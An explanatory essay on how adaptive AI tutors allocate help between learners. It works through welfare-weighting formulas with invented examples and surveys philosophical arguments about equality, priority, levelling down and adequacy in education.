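# Should AI tutors equalize outcomes or maximize each learner's gains?

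## What an adaptive tutor distributes and what it can be told to aim for

An adaptive tutor is a program that chooses practice problems, hints or explanations based on its estimate of what a learner knows. Researchers began building such programs in the late 1960s, often for subjects like algebra and physics, where a computer can check each line of working. In the last few years, companies have also built them on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and "AI tutor" now covers both kinds. Both are attractive because one-to-one teaching by a person works well but costs too much for most schools to offer widely.

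An adaptive tutor has to treat learners differently, so someone has to decide whom the difference should favour. Suppose Ana and Ben are in the same mathematics class. Ana still gets fractions wrong, a topic the class finished last year, while Ben has done all of this term's work and could start on next year's. The school and its software could put their spare effort into Ana until she catches up. They could put it wherever it would raise the class average most, which might mean helping either child. Or they could take each child as far as that child can go, regardless of the gap between them. Choosing among these aims is a question of value, but how much each child would gain, and whether helping one takes anything away from the other, are questions of fact that depend on how the software works and what is in short supply.

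### How the software decides

In *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems*, VanLehn describes the older programs as two nested loops. The outer loop picks the next task, usually a problem that takes from a few minutes to an hour. The inner loop runs once for each step the learner takes towards a solution. It can mark the step, offer a hint and update a record of what the learner seems to know. The outer loop then uses that record to choose the next task.

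The record starts from a list of skills, such as "combine the terms containing x". After each answer, the software raises or lowers its estimate of the probability that the pupil has learned the skill, allowing for lucky guesses and careless slips. Researchers call this knowledge tracing. Designers can use the estimates to choose problems in several ways. *Optimizing Mastery Learning by Fast-Forwarding Over-Practice Steps* (Xia, Schmucker and colleagues, 2025) compares a common rule, which selects the hardest available problem, with one that selects the easiest problem that still includes an unlearned skill. Practice on a skill stops when the estimate reaches the mastery threshold, often 95%. Commercial products use their own scales. IXL, a widely used mathematics program, scores each skill from 0 to 100 and treats anything above 80 as proficient.

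Under rules like these, Ana gets a long run of fraction problems and Ben gets a short one. If the course lets pupils move at their own speed, the faster ones get further and further ahead. In *Equity and Artificial Intelligence in Education*, Holstein and Doroudi (2021) imagine one pupil on chapter 3 while a classmate has reached chapter 25. They suggest instead keeping the class roughly together and giving the faster pupils deeper work on the same topic.

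Tutors that run on language models often lack these parts. The simplest version is a general chatbot instructed to help without giving away answers. It responds to the conversation and need not keep a list of skills. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) coded 88 studies of language-model tutors and found an explicit estimate of the learner's knowledge in only 20. In 14 of those, the estimate affected what the tutor did next. *Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that a language model predicted learners' next answers less accurately than a small network trained for that job, and that its estimates of mastery sometimes moved in the wrong direction. Models have improved since those tests, but Ana's teacher still can't inspect an estimate of what she knows if the tutor doesn't keep an explicit one.

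Some developers therefore split the work between a language model and other software. *From Untamed Black Box to Interpretable Pedagogical Orchestration* (2026) describes a design in which knowledge tracing and fixed rules determine whether the pupil gets a hint or moves on, and the language model only words the reply. In *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* (2026), a small separate program chooses the order of topics and a language model handles the dialogue. This combination beat language models working alone, though only in tests with simulated students.

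In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried a fuller version on Taipei high-school students learning Python. Their system uses students' chats with the tutor and edits to their code to estimate where each student started, how fast the student learns and the highest level the student could reach. It then simulates many sequences of easier and harder problems, finds the one with the best predicted result for that student, and sets its first problem. Once the student finishes that problem, the system repeats the whole calculation.

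The two kinds of tutor also differ in who starts the help. The Algebra Cognitive Tutor, one of VanLehn's examples, gives a hint after two wrong steps in a row, whether or not the pupil wants one. Most chatbot tutors help only pupils who ask, and a pupil who is lost may not know what to ask. *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) cites a two-year trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's chatbot, in 18 middle schools, where students engaged with it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made mistakes.

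### What runs short

Another copy of a tutoring program costs almost nothing, but several things around the software stay scarce. For some of them, but not all, one learner's use leaves less for another.

The first thing an adaptive tutor distributes is the learner's own time. Asher and colleagues gave 400 adults practice at setting up equations. Those whom a chatbot questioned step by step after each mistake learned more than those who read an explanation, but their session took nearly twice as long. Time can also go to the wrong skill. In records from 164 middle-school pupils, Xia and colleagues found that the average pupil practiced simplifying divisions about 18 times, nearly 10 of them after mastering the skill, but practiced combining variable terms only about once. Fewer than 7% ever mastered combining variable terms. Dividing a pupil's time among skills is a real allocation problem,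 but the time one pupil saves can't be given to another.

When every pupil has a screen, a forty-minute lesson gives each of them forty minutes with the tutor. Pupils' interests conflict when the class has to move on together, because a teacher who waits for one pupil makes the others wait too. VanLehn notes that courses in which the class moves together seldom use mastery learning, which keeps each pupil on a unit until the pupil has learned it. VanLehn adds that developers commonly build an elaborate system for choosing tasks and then find that teachers cannot use it.

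Human tutors have to divide their time among pupils. In *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles*, Gurung, Thomas and colleagues (2026) studied a middle school where pupils practised on IXL while tutors helped over video. Each session had about 30 minutes for practice. For pupils who had scored below their grade's median on the previous year's state test, one tutor checked on about four in turn, spending roughly seven and a half minutes with each. For pupils at or above the median, one tutor covered about ten and helped when asked, giving each between one and three minutes. This is an allocation rule, meaning a rule that decides how much of a limited resource each learner receives, and tutor time given to one group is unavailable to the other.

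Whether students draw on the same money for stronger models depends on who pays. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) uses illustrative input prices of $5 per million tokens (word fragments) for a top model and $0.20 for a small one, a 25-fold difference. Families who pay for themselves don't compete for the same money, but the service they get varies. New England Public Media (2026) reported in June that free ChatGPT users could send 10 messages every five hours before dropping to a weaker model, while $20 a month bought up to 1,280 messages a day. When a school district pays for everyone from one budget, sending Ben's hard questions to the expensive model leaves less money for Ana's.

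Developers' attention is the easiest of these to overlook. Time a team spends on one kind of learner is not available for others. Holstein and Doroudi describe a tutor whose hints exist only in English, and they cite a worry that the schools most willing to test early versions tend to be relatively privileged, so that designs come to fit their pupils' needs. *TutorCaseBench* (2026) covers one neglected area by testing how language models respond to the difficult behaviour common among pupils with learning and behavioural difficulties. The best of 11 models met a marking criterion in only 55.8% of open-ended cases.

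So the choice between helping Ana and helping Ben is sharpest when they have to share a human tutor's time, a budget, developers' time or a lesson that moves at one speed. When both practise at home on software that each can use freely, helping one takes nothing from the other. The gap between them may still grow, and people disagree about whether that is bad in itself, but closing it would not require taking help from one child to give to the other.

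### Five goals

A tutoring system's objective is the quantity it maximizes or minimizes, whether its designers stated it or only implied it through the rules they chose. Five objectives come up repeatedly in arguments about AI tutors.

The average-gain goal is to make the mean improvement across all learners as large as possible. A point for Ana counts the same as a point for Ben, so the tutor gives help wherever it adds the most points. The gap-closing goal is to make the difference in outcomes between learners, or between groups of learners, as small as possible. Levelling down, which means making Ben worse off with no benefit to Ana, can satisfy this goal literally, but hardly anyone wants that.

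Priority weighting gives more weight to gains by learners who are further behind. If Ana's points have a welfare weight of 2 and Ben's have 1, Ana gets the tutor unless Ben would gain more than twice as much. Ben's gains always count for something, so this goal never gives a reason to hold him back. The threshold goal is to bring as many learners as possible up to a set standard, such as a pass mark, so progress that leaves a learner on the same side of that standard doesn't count.

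Individual maximization means taking each learner as far as that learner can go, without comparing learners. It suits software that each pupil uses alone, and it is probably what most people picture when they hear "personalized". It is incomplete when learners share a resource. If Ana and Ben both need the same tutor at the same time, the goal of doing the most for each of them does not determine whom the tutor should help, so the choice requires another goal.

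Developers rarely publish an objective as a formula, but Xu (2026), in *FairTutor*, does. The system sends most questions to a cheap model and a few to an expensive one, and its stated aim is to maximize

E[Q] − λE[C] − γΔ

Here E[Q] is the average quality of the replies that pupils on a tight budget receive, E[C] is the average cost, and Δ is the average difference in quality between what premium users get and what budget users get. The numbers λ and γ set how heavily cost and the gap count. In a small test on 50 synthetic questions, marked out of five, the system cut the gap from 0.47 with the cheap model alone to 0.11, at 28% of the cost of using the expensive model throughout. (Xu set the thresholds for switching models by hand and left full optimization of the formula to later work.)

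The gap penalty in this formula only gives quality more weight relative to cost. Premium users always get the expensive model, so their average quality is a fixed number P, and Δ equals P − E[Q]. Substituting this gives (1 + γ)E[Q] − λE[C] − γP, where the last term is a constant. When a system can change quality only for the worse-off learners, raising their quality and closing the gap are the same task. The two goals differ once the system also controls what the better-off learners receive, as it does when Ana and Ben share a tutor.

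### How researchers measure gains and gaps

Telling these goals apart in practice takes a few statistical terms. Prior attainment is what a learner could already do before the tutoring. Researchers usually measure it with an earlier test, which is how they know that Ana is behind. The standard deviation (SD) describes how widely scores are spread, and researchers use it as a unit to compare effects across tests scored on different scales. In the Taipei trial, Chung and colleagues found that students whose problems the system chose scored 0.15 SD higher on the final exam than students who worked through a fixed sequence. If scores follow the usual bell curve, that effect would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 56th percentile.

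The trial's average hides a difference between beginners, for whom the effect was 0.215 SD, and students who already knew some Python, for whom it was 0.008 SD, or practically nothing. When the same tutoring helps one group more than another, the difference is called a differential effect. Finding one doesn't by itself show whether the result is good or bad. Someone who favours gap closing will welcome the Taipei pattern, while someone who favours individual maximization will ask why the experienced students gained so little.

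Kizilcec and Lee (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Education*, describe three possible outcomes when a tool helps everyone. The gap closes if the group that started behind gains more, stays the same if both groups gain equally, and widens if the group ahead gains more. They call the second outcome equality and the first equity, though other writers use these words more loosely.

Their groups are social ones, such as richer and poorer pupils. A school that promises to "close the gap" has to say whether it means the gap between such groups or the gap between individuals, because a tutor can close the first while widening the second. Suppose two poorer pupils score 40 and 60, averaging 50, and two richer pupils score 50 and 70, averaging 60. If a tutor raises the poorer pupil with 60 to 80, both groups average 60 and the social gap is gone. But the pupil with 40 has gained nothing, and the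 difference between the lowest and highest scores has grown from 30 points to 40.

### Goals that nobody wrote down

Many tutoring systems have no stated goal of this kind, but their rules imply one. In *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, Lee and Park (2026) classified 14,637 replies from a chatbot that 203 students used as a tutor in a university course on AI. More than 95% of the replies explained the material or solved the problem outright, where a teacher might have given a hint. Such replies serve the goal of finishing the task, which may differ from the goal of learning from it.

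Simple rules also rest on assumptions. A program that ends practice after, say, three correct answers in a row applies the same test to every pupil. Holstein and Doroudi point out that this test assumes a view of how people learn that may not fit every pupil, so that some move on too early. The median cutoff in the video-tutoring study gives more human time to the lower half of each grade. This is close to priority weighting, except that it treats a pupil just under the line exactly like one far below it. Holstein and Doroudi accept that trade-offs between advanced and struggling pupils may be unavoidable, but they object that designers often make them "by default".

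A system's implied goal is also easy to misjudge from its results. The Taipei system looked for the sequence with the best predicted outcome for each student, without comparing students, which is almost pure individual maximization. Beginners still gained the most, so someone who saw only the exam scores might have concluded that the designers meant to close a gap.

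## How each goal divides the same hours of tutoring

Suppose Ana scores 40 out of 100 on a mathematics test, Ben scores 70, and one human tutor has 12 hours to divide between them. Ana gains 3√h points from h hours of help, and Ben gains 4√h. Returns diminish, so four times the hours bring only twice the gain. Ben gains more from the same amount of help, perhaps because he has fewer gaps in what he already knows. These invented numbers show what a school commits itself to when it picks a goal, but they can't be used to predict how much real pupils would gain or to decide which goal is right.

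| Rule for dividing the hours | Ana's hours | Ben's hours | Total gain | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 4.3 | 7.7 | 17.3 | 34.8 |
| Equal hours | 6.0 | 6.0 | 17.1 | 32.4 |
| Equal gains | 7.7 | 4.3 | 16.6 | 30.0 |
| Ana's points count double | 8.3 | 3.7 | 16.3 | 29.0 |
| Smallest gap | 12.0 | 0.0 | 10.4 | 19.6 |

(The totals and gaps come from unrounded hours.)

To get the highest average, the tutor gives each bit of time to whoever would gain more from it, until both would gain the same from the next bit. After *a* hours Ana is gaining 3/(2√*a*) points an hour, and after *b* hours Ben is gaining 4/(2√*b*). These rates are equal when Ben has 16/9 as many hours as Ana, or 7.7 hours to her 4.3, and both are gaining about 0.72 points an hour. A simple form of priority weighting counts Ana's points double, which replaces the 3 in her rate with a 6 and nearly doubles her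 share of the hours.

At the highest-average split, both children gain at the same rate, so moving a little time between them barely lowers the total. Moving one hour from Ben to Ana lowers it by 0.06 points and narrows the gap by 1.4. Going from the highest-average split to equal hours lowers the total by about 0.07 points for each point of gap closed. That loss rises to 0.24 between equal hours and double weight, and to 0.63 between double weight and giving Ana all the hours. Ana's twelfth hour brings her 0.4 points, while a first hour would bring Ben 4.

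The square root probably overstates that last figure, because it makes the first minutes of help the most productive, and a real tutor may spend them finding out what Ben knows. But with any smooth curves that have diminishing returns, shifting a little time away from the split with the largest total gain barely reduces that total. So a school that cares even slightly about the gap has a reason to give Ana somewhat more than 4.3 hours.

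### When each child has separate hours

Now suppose the help comes from software that both children can use at home, for 12 hours each. Both should then use all their hours, whether the goal is to maximize the average gain or each child's own gain. Ana reaches 50.4 and Ben 83.9, for a total gain of 24.2, and the gap grows from 30 points to 33.5. To keep the gap at 30, Ben would have to stop after 6.75 hours.

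With the shared tutor, the school has to combine individual maximization with some rule for dividing the hours. Maximizing the sum of the children's gains also maximizes their average. Requiring that both gain the same amount gives Ana 7.7 hours. *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (Chen and Hooker, 2021) describes a third option, a rule from bargaining theory by Kalai and Smorodinsky that gives each person the same fraction of the most they could have gained if nobody else counted. With the tutor to herself, Ana could gain 10.4 points, and Ben could gain 13.9 with the tutor to himself. Six hours each gives both children 71% of their maximum gain. The rule produces equal hours here only because the two learning curves have the same shape. If Ben's curve flattened out sooner than Ana's, he would reach 71% of his maximum in less time.

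A free hour separates gap closing from priority weighting. Suppose the children have had six hours each, and a volunteer offers Ben one more but isn't able to teach Ana. Ben would gain 0.8 points and the gap would grow by 0.8. A school that wants only the smallest gap should turn the volunteer away. A school that counts Ana's points double should accept, since the hour costs her nothing. (Whether it could ever be right to turn the volunteer away is part of the moral argument about levelling down.)

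### The general rule

Doubling Ana's points is crude, because the weight stays at 2 however close she gets to Ben. Economists usually let the weight depend on the score. The school picks a function u that turns each learner's final score s into a value, and then divides the hours so as to

maximize u(s₁) + u(s₂) + … + u(sₙ), subject to h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ ≤ H

where H is the number of hours available. A common choice for the function is

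u(s) = s^(1−ε) / (1−ε), with u(s) = log s when ε = 1

The number ε, which is zero or more, sets how strongly the school favours learners with low scores. A learner at score s has a welfare weight of s^(−ε), which is the amount one extra point for that learner adds to the sum. A learner with half another's score has twice the weight when ε is 1 and four times the weight when ε is 2. *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* (Pardeshi, Foubert and Singh, 2026) traces this family of functions to a 1970 paper by the economist Anthony Atkinson.

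At the best division, every learner who receives help satisfies the same condition:

welfare weight × marginal gain = λ

Marginal gain is the points per hour that a learner would get from a little more time, and λ is a single number for the whole group. If the product were larger for Ana than for Ben, moving some time from Ben to Ana would raise the sum, so the division wouldn't be the best one. A learner whose product is already below λ before any help gets no hours.

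At ε = 0 every weight is 1, so the rule maximizes average gain and gives Ana 4.3 hours. Her share rises to 7.2 hours at ε = 1, 9.2 at ε = 2 and 11.5 at ε = 5. Doubling her points corresponds to an ε of about 1.5. As ε becomes very large, the rule depends almost entirely on the lowest score, which Chen and Hooker connect with the philosopher John Rawls's principle that inequalities are acceptable only if they help the worst-off. Ana would still be behind Ben after 12 hours, so she gets practically all of them, as she does under the smallest-gap goal. The two goals differ if Ana reaches a point where more help does nothing for her. Under any finite ε the remaining hours then go to Ben, while a school that looks only at the gap would rather leave them unused.

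Whether a school applies the function to final scores or to gains matters as much as ε, so two schools could publish the same formula with the same ε and treat Ana quite differently. The figures above use final scores, which gives Ana priority because she started behind. If the school uses gains instead, the function ignores where the children started. With ε = 1, each child gets six hours, and with a very large ε, the children make equal gains.

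The division of hours also depends on the test's scale. Suppose the publisher adds 500 points to every score, so Ana starts at 540 and Ben at 570. Neither child has changed, but at ε = 1 the weights are now nearly equal and Ana's share drops from 7.2 hours to 4.7. The formula uses ratios between scores, and a zero on a school test rarely means that a child knows nothing. Pardeshi and colleagues also cover a family of formulas, named after the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm, in which the weights depend on differences in points. Adding 500 to every score doesn't change the division under these formulas. They seem safer for test scores, though multiplying every score by the same number would still change the result.

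Under some rules, a small change in a parameter can shift the hours abruptly. Chen and Hooker describe one that favours anyone whose level is within a chosen distance, Δ, of the lowest. With two learners, the rule adds up the children's scores if the final gap is larger than Δ, and otherwise counts only Ana's. Chen and Hooker suggest that Δ may be easier to interpret in practice than a parameter like ε. In this example, though, raising Δ from 26 to 27 points would take away all of Ben's hours, because Ana gets 4.3 hours when Δ is below about 26.5 and all 12 when it is above.

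All of these rules require knowing the marginal gains, which nobody knows in advance. Pardeshi and colleagues developed a method for learning them while allocating slots, and they mention a school district's tutoring slots as one use. The method starts with optimistic guesses about how much each person benefits, allocates slots as if those guesses were right, and corrects them as results come in. They prove that the welfare lost to wrong guesses grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. But they assume that a person's average benefit from a slot never changes, whereas Ana's changes with every hour she receives, so the guarantee doesn't carry over directly to tutoring.

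### How economists applied it to teachers

*The production and distribution of cognitive skills within schools* (Brown and Saks, 1975) set out a general economic model of this problem that could include teaching in small groups. Brown and Saks followed it in 1987 with *The microeconomics of the allocation of teachers' time and student learning*. In the later model, as described in *What do teachers want?* (Deneus and Ooghe, 2025), a teacher divides a fixed amount of time between individual pupils and the whole class. The teacher aims for the highest average of "transformed" test scores, which is the sum of u(s) divided by the number of pupils, where s is a pupil's score and u is the transformation.

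A classroom teacher's problem differs from that of Ana and Ben's tutor because a minute of explanation at the board reaches every pupil at once. At the best division, another minute at the board produces the same total weighted gain across the class as another minute with any pupil who gets individual help. At the highest-average split, an hour alone with Ana or Ben was worth 0.72 points. In a class of 25 where individual help was worth that much, an hour at the board would match it if the pupils gained an average of about 0.03 points each. So whole-class teaching can raise the average more than individual help does, even when each pupil learns very little from it.

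Deneus and Ooghe extend the model to small groups and to the work pupils do alone while the teacher is busy. The marginal gain then becomes what a pupil learns from a minute of teaching minus what the pupil would have learned alone in that minute. They asked Flemish primary teachers how much an extra weekly hour of individual teaching or self-study would raise each pupil's mathematics score, on a scale of 100. The answers averaged about 13 points for individual teaching and 4 for self-study, a net gain of 9. These are teachers' guesses, and Deneus and Ooghe think some teachers misunderstood the question, but the subtraction matters for software too. If Ben can learn a lot alone from a practice program and Ana can learn little from it, the tutor's time is worth more with Ana than the original curves suggest.

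Their version also accounts for pupils learning from each other. If Ana passes on some of what the tutor teaches her, an hour with her counts for more. With the same conditions, one can work backwards from how a teacher spends time to estimate the weights the teacher seems to be using.

### Pass marks and missing prerequisites

Under a threshold goal, the tutor first helps the pupils who need the fewest hours to pass. If the pass mark is 50, Ana needs 10 more points, which takes her 11.1 hours. If she and Ben are the only pupils, she gets those hours. But suppose the tutor also has Cara, who scores 44, and Dev, who scores 47, and both learn at Ana's rate. Cara needs four hours to pass and Dev needs one. The tutor can get both to pass in five hours, and the remaining seven aren't enough for Ana. Helping Ana first would leave 0.9 hours, too little even for Dev.

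At most two more learners can therefore pass, and Ana is not one of them. The seven spare hours could raise her score only to 48, and Ben has already passed, so those hours can't produce another pass. If the school raises the pass mark to 80, only Ben can reach it, in 6.25 hours, so he gets priority under the same goal. A threshold goal thus favours learners just below the pass mark, wherever the school sets it, and doesn't consistently favour weaker or stronger ones.

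Learning can have thresholds, and then it is wrong to assume diminishing returns. *A Mathematical Theory of Understanding* (Taşkesen, 2026) models a learner who can't use a lesson until they have learned the ones it builds on. Reaching a given topic takes some minimum number of lessons, and with the right teaching that number is certain to be enough. Suppose three identical pupils each need five hours to reach a topic and the tutor has 12 hours. If the tutor splits the time equally, each pupil gets four hours and none reaches the topic. Giving five hours each to two pupils gets both of them there and leaves two hours over.

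Equal sharing lost almost none of the possible gain in the example of Ana and Ben, but here it loses all of it. The condition about equal marginal gains doesn't help either, because an extra hour produces no gain until the last one. But this theorem is about a model that counts only completed topics. A pupil who has had four of the five hours has still learned four hours' worth of prerequisites and may finish next week. The result applies best to a short course with a fixed end, where a pupil who falls just short has no later chance to finish.

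Prerequisites also limit how much time a teacher can save by teaching everyone together. Taşkesen constructs a case in which each learner needs a different chain of lessons to reach the same topic, and only the last lesson is useful to everyone. Three learners who need five lessons each would take 15 lessons if taught one at a time and 13 if taught together. Software that teaches all three at once, each on a separate chain, finishes in the time of five lessons. Taşkesen designed this case to be as bad as possible for group teaching, and real classmates share far more than their last lesson.

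### When the weaker learner gains more per hour

Much of the conflict between the goals in the table comes from the assumption that Ben gains more from each hour. If Ana instead gains 4√h and Ben 3√h, the highest-average split gives Ana 7.7 hours and Ben 4.3. The total gain is still 17.3, but the gap falls to 25.2 points. This split has a higher average and a smaller gap than equal hours, so a school that wanted either one would move time from Ben to Ana. Priority weighting also favors giving Ana more time. If each child has their own 12 hours of software, the gap shrinks from 30 points to 26.5 without Ben giving up any time.

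The two goals agree only for Ana's first 7.7 hours. After that, giving her more time still narrows the gap but lowers the total, because Ben would gain more from that time than she would. The goals would agree for all 12 hours only if Ana gained at least as much from her last hour as Ben would from his first. If Ana gained a steady two points an hour and Ben a steady one, for example, giving her all 12 hours would produce both the highest average and the smallest gap, with Ana at 64 and Ben at 70.

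So how sharp the dispute is depends partly on which learners gain more from another hour, and for how long. The Taipei trial, where beginners gained most, is one piece of evidence. If that pattern held for a tutor whose time pupils had to share, a school that wanted the highest average and a school that wanted the smallest gap would both start with the beginners.

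## Ethical arguments over who should get teaching effort

When the goals conflict, a school can calculate what it would give up by choosing each one, but it still needs a reason to prefer one. The sociologist Christopher Jencks looked for such reasons in a 1988 paper, "Whom Must We Treat Equally for Educational Opportunity to Be Equal?" He imagines a teacher, Ms. Higgins, who is teaching her pupils to read and wants to give them equal opportunity, but has limited time to divide among them. She could follow any of five principles that sound reasonable, but following any one of them alone leads to results that most people would reject.

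### Ms. Higgins's five principles

Under democratic equality, Ms. Higgins gives every pupil the same time and attention, regardless of how well they read or how hard they try. This is the equal-hours rule that gave Ana and Ben six hours each. It is easy to explain to parents, but a child who reads fluently gets as much help as one who can't read at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Educational Opportunity* cites the political philosopher Michael Walzer's remark that a reading teacher's job is to teach children to read, not merely to offer them the chance. The philosopher Harry Brighouse notes in *Moral and Political Aspects of Education* (2009) that most developed countries already depart from equal shares for children with disabilities.

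Under moralistic justice, a teacher rewards effort, whatever it achieves. *Navigating Educational Opportunity*, a teaching guide by the Center for Ethics & Education, compares this to an unspoken bargain in which the teacher does her best for pupils who do theirs. But pupils' circumstances affect their effort. In one of the guide's examples, Steven fell behind at very poor schools, has come to believe that work won't help him catch up, and is trying less and less. A teacher who rewards effort would give him less help, which would confirm his belief. In another example, Serena can't stay after class for help because the school bus is her only way home.

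Humane justice compensates pupils for disadvantages, and Jencks divides it into a weak and a strong form. The weak form covers only disadvantages that come from a child's home or earlier schooling. In a podcast episode that shares the guide's title, Avra Reddy and the philosopher Jaime Ahlberg discuss the reasoning that every student has an equal claim on educational resources over a lifetime, so one who has had less so far should get more now. But children with the same needs can have different histories. The guide compares Marc, who is deaf because of a heritable condition, with Pedro, who lost his hearing to a childhood disease. Weak humane justice seems to favour Pedro, although both boys need the same help. Reddy asks about a class in which the one rich pupil is doing far worse than the others, who are all poor. Ahlberg agrees that under this principle the teacher would help the poor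 pupils first, and adds that anyone who dislikes that conclusion probably rejects the principle.

Strong humane justice avoids these results by counting every disadvantage, including heritable ones, so Ms. Higgins first helps whoever is furthest behind. But if the worst reader never catches up, she may never be able to stop. Jencks asks what principle would justify her in not devoting her life to that reader, and leaves the question open. Ahlberg calls this the bottomless pit problem and says it also arises in health care, where one patient could use resources without limit.

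The fifth principle, utilitarianism, aims at the greatest total benefit, so it gives children no special claim to attention just because they are behind. Jencks connects it with the idea that people perform better when they compete for unequal rewards. If Ms. Higgins's attention is one of those rewards, it should go to the best readers. A utilitarian who doubts that eight-year-olds need such incentives could instead send her to whichever pupil would gain most from the next ten minutes of her time.

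### Equality

Brighouse describes two versions of educational equality. In the meritocratic version, a child's prospects for achievement should depend on talent and effort, but not on social class. In the radical version, they should depend on effort alone. Both versions support giving Ana extra help if she is behind because she changed schools every year while her parents looked for work, but only the radical version supports it if she is behind because she finds mathematics harder than Ben does.

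The case for both the meritocratic and radical versions rests on what education leads to. In the blog post *More on Equity and Equality in Education* (2009), Brighouse says the case would be weak if education only affected who gets more money, but it also affects who gets interesting work, status, control over daily life, better health and a longer life. Society distributes these things very unequally and uses education to help decide who gets them. It seems unfair for children to do badly in that competition because of something they aren't responsible for. Since nobody chooses their talents any more than their parents, this reasoning moves people from the meritocratic version towards the radical one.

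The radical version has a serious problem because some children have cognitive disabilities so severe that no amount of teaching would bring them level with the rest. Full equality would then require holding everyone else back. In another post, *Educational Equity and Educational Equality* (2009), Brighouse accepts that the principle, taken alone, would call for lobotomizing able children. He still endorses the principle because others, such as the one against injuring people, matter more and limit what anyone may do for the sake of equality.

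Schools more often promise "equity", but the term is ambiguous. *Conceptions of Educational Equity* (Levinson, Geron and Brighouse, 2022) lists at least five meanings in current use, including equal outcomes for every child and equal resources. Ana would get far more of the tutor's time if equity meant equal outcomes than if it meant equal resources. Brighouse thinks the vagueness can be useful because it lets people who disagree about philosophy work together to help low achievers. But it also lets a school claim to be pursuing equity when it has done very little.

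### Levelling down and priority

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1997) set out the best-known objection to valuing equality for its own sake. Suppose a misfortune makes the better-off as badly off as everyone else and helps nobody. If inequality is bad in itself, the misfortune has made things better in at least one way, but many people can't see any way in which it has. The same issue arises with the volunteer who could teach only Ben, since turning the offer down would deprive Ben of an hour's learning and give Ana nothing.

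Brighouse and the political theorist Adam Swift answer the levelling-down objection in *Educational Equality versus Educational Adequacy* (2009). Someone who values equality can value other things too, so they can accept the volunteer's offer and still think the larger gap unfair. This shows that egalitarians needn't level down in practice, but it doesn't satisfy a critic who thinks the smaller gap has no value when nobody is better off for it. The two sides disagree about whether something can be unfair, and bad for that reason, without being bad for anyone.

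Parfit describes an alternative, the priority view, which is the moral position behind priority weighting. He compares it to altitude. People high on a mountain find it harder to breathe, but they would find it just as hard if nobody were below them. Similarly, the reason to help Ana is that her own mathematics is weak, and that reason would be just as strong if Ben had never joined the class.

The priority view gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Parfit warns against measuring these benefits in units of resources, because the same resources usually do more for people who are worse off. Hours of teaching are therefore the wrong unit for a school to use, and test points may be too. Going from 40 to 41 might let Ana compare two prices, while going from 70 to 71 might mean Ben makes one fewer careless mistake. A school has to judge how much each gain matters to the child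 before it applies any extra weight.

Versions of the priority view differ in how much extra weight they give the worst-off. Counting Ana's points double still left Ben some of the tutor's time, but some versions give the worst-off absolute priority. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that such a view might leave extremely talented pupils with no state-funded teaching unless teaching them helped the least well-off. It also notes that the priority view is insensitive to gaps higher up, such as the one between average pupils and the top 1%.

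Brighouse and Swift give priority to people's prospects for a good life, which can be a reason not to give Ana the most teaching. If Ben would become a doctor in a town that has none, training him might do more for the worst-off than another hour of teaching Ana. That is a question of fact, and they think the answer depends on the society. Where taxes spread new wealth widely and professionals see their work as public service, educating the able probably helps everyone. In more unequal societies, the able may keep most of the benefit and may even do harm. Brighouse and Swift give the example of wealthy Londoners who buy second homes in rural Wales and raise prices until local children can't afford to stay.

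### When one pupil's gain costs another

A gain for Ben can also leave Ana worse off without using up time that she could have had, if they are competing for a limited number of places. Suppose a selective school has 100 places, and Ana's entrance score ranks her 100th. Five pupils below her then hire tutors and move into the top 100. Ana is now 105th and has lost her place, although she knows as much mathematics as before. The tutoring taught five children something but created no places, so five children gained a place and five lost one.

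Philosophers call education of this kind a positional good. Brighouse's post *More on Positional Goods* (2004), which summarizes a paper with Swift, defines this as a good whose absolute value to its owner depends on the owner's place in the distribution. Brighouse and Swift argue that levelling down such a good can leave some people better off in absolute terms. If nobody had hired a tutor, Ana would have her place. So someone who cares only about how well the worst-off are doing can still have a reason to narrow a gap in education. Devon Cass describes this as a reply to people who prefer priority for the worst-off, or a guaranteed minimum, to equality.

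If Ana and Ben are competing for the last place at the selective school, Ana may lose it if Ben gets the volunteer's extra hour. Refusing the hour might then help Ana, rather than only depriving Ben. But one of them will miss out either way, so a school that refused the hour would still need a reason to prefer that Ana get the place, such as her having had worse teaching until now.

The argument is much weaker for skills that are useful regardless of what other people can do. A child who learns to read can follow a recipe or enjoy a novel just as well if the rest of the class can read too. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that such benefits may even grow as more people share them. When Ana and Ben each had their own software, both improved, but Ben improved more. Both are better off if they want the mathematics for its own sake or for daily life. But if they are about to sit the same entrance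 exam, Ana may have a lower chance of a place even though she knows more mathematics than before.

Most schooling has value both for a learner's rank and apart from it, so holding Ben back to protect Ana's rank also deprives him of mathematics he could have used and enjoyed. Kotzee (2013), in *Educational Justice, Epistemic Justice, and Leveling Down*, argues that Brighouse and Swift's case for levelling down fails on its own terms, and that treating the problem as a balance between the two kinds of value distracts from what education does for people apart from rank. Freiman, in *Poverty, Partiality, and the Purchase of Expensive Education*, objects on behalf of the worst-off. Rich parents will favour their own children whatever the rules, and Freiman argues that poorer children get more of the side benefits when those parents can spend freely on education than when the state caps their spending.

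Another response is to make rank matter less. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the philosopher Lesley Jacobs's idea of "stakes fairness", which holds that a single competition shouldn't decide who gets health care, leisure and a good income all at once. If less depended on the selective school's 100 places, Ben's extra hour would do Ana less harm. But when a reader made a similar point under Brighouse's post on equity, Brighouse replied that teachers and school officials can't change the inequality their pupils will enter and have to decide what to do in the meantime.

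### Enough for every child

The philosophers Debra Satz and Elizabeth Anderson think justice requires schools to aim for adequacy. Anderson's *Fair Opportunity in Education* (2007) discusses a shift in the United States from demanding equal funding for rich and poor children to demanding that every child reach an adequate level. Brighouse and Swift see the shift as partly tactical, because state constitutions give courts a stronger basis for requiring adequacy than equality.

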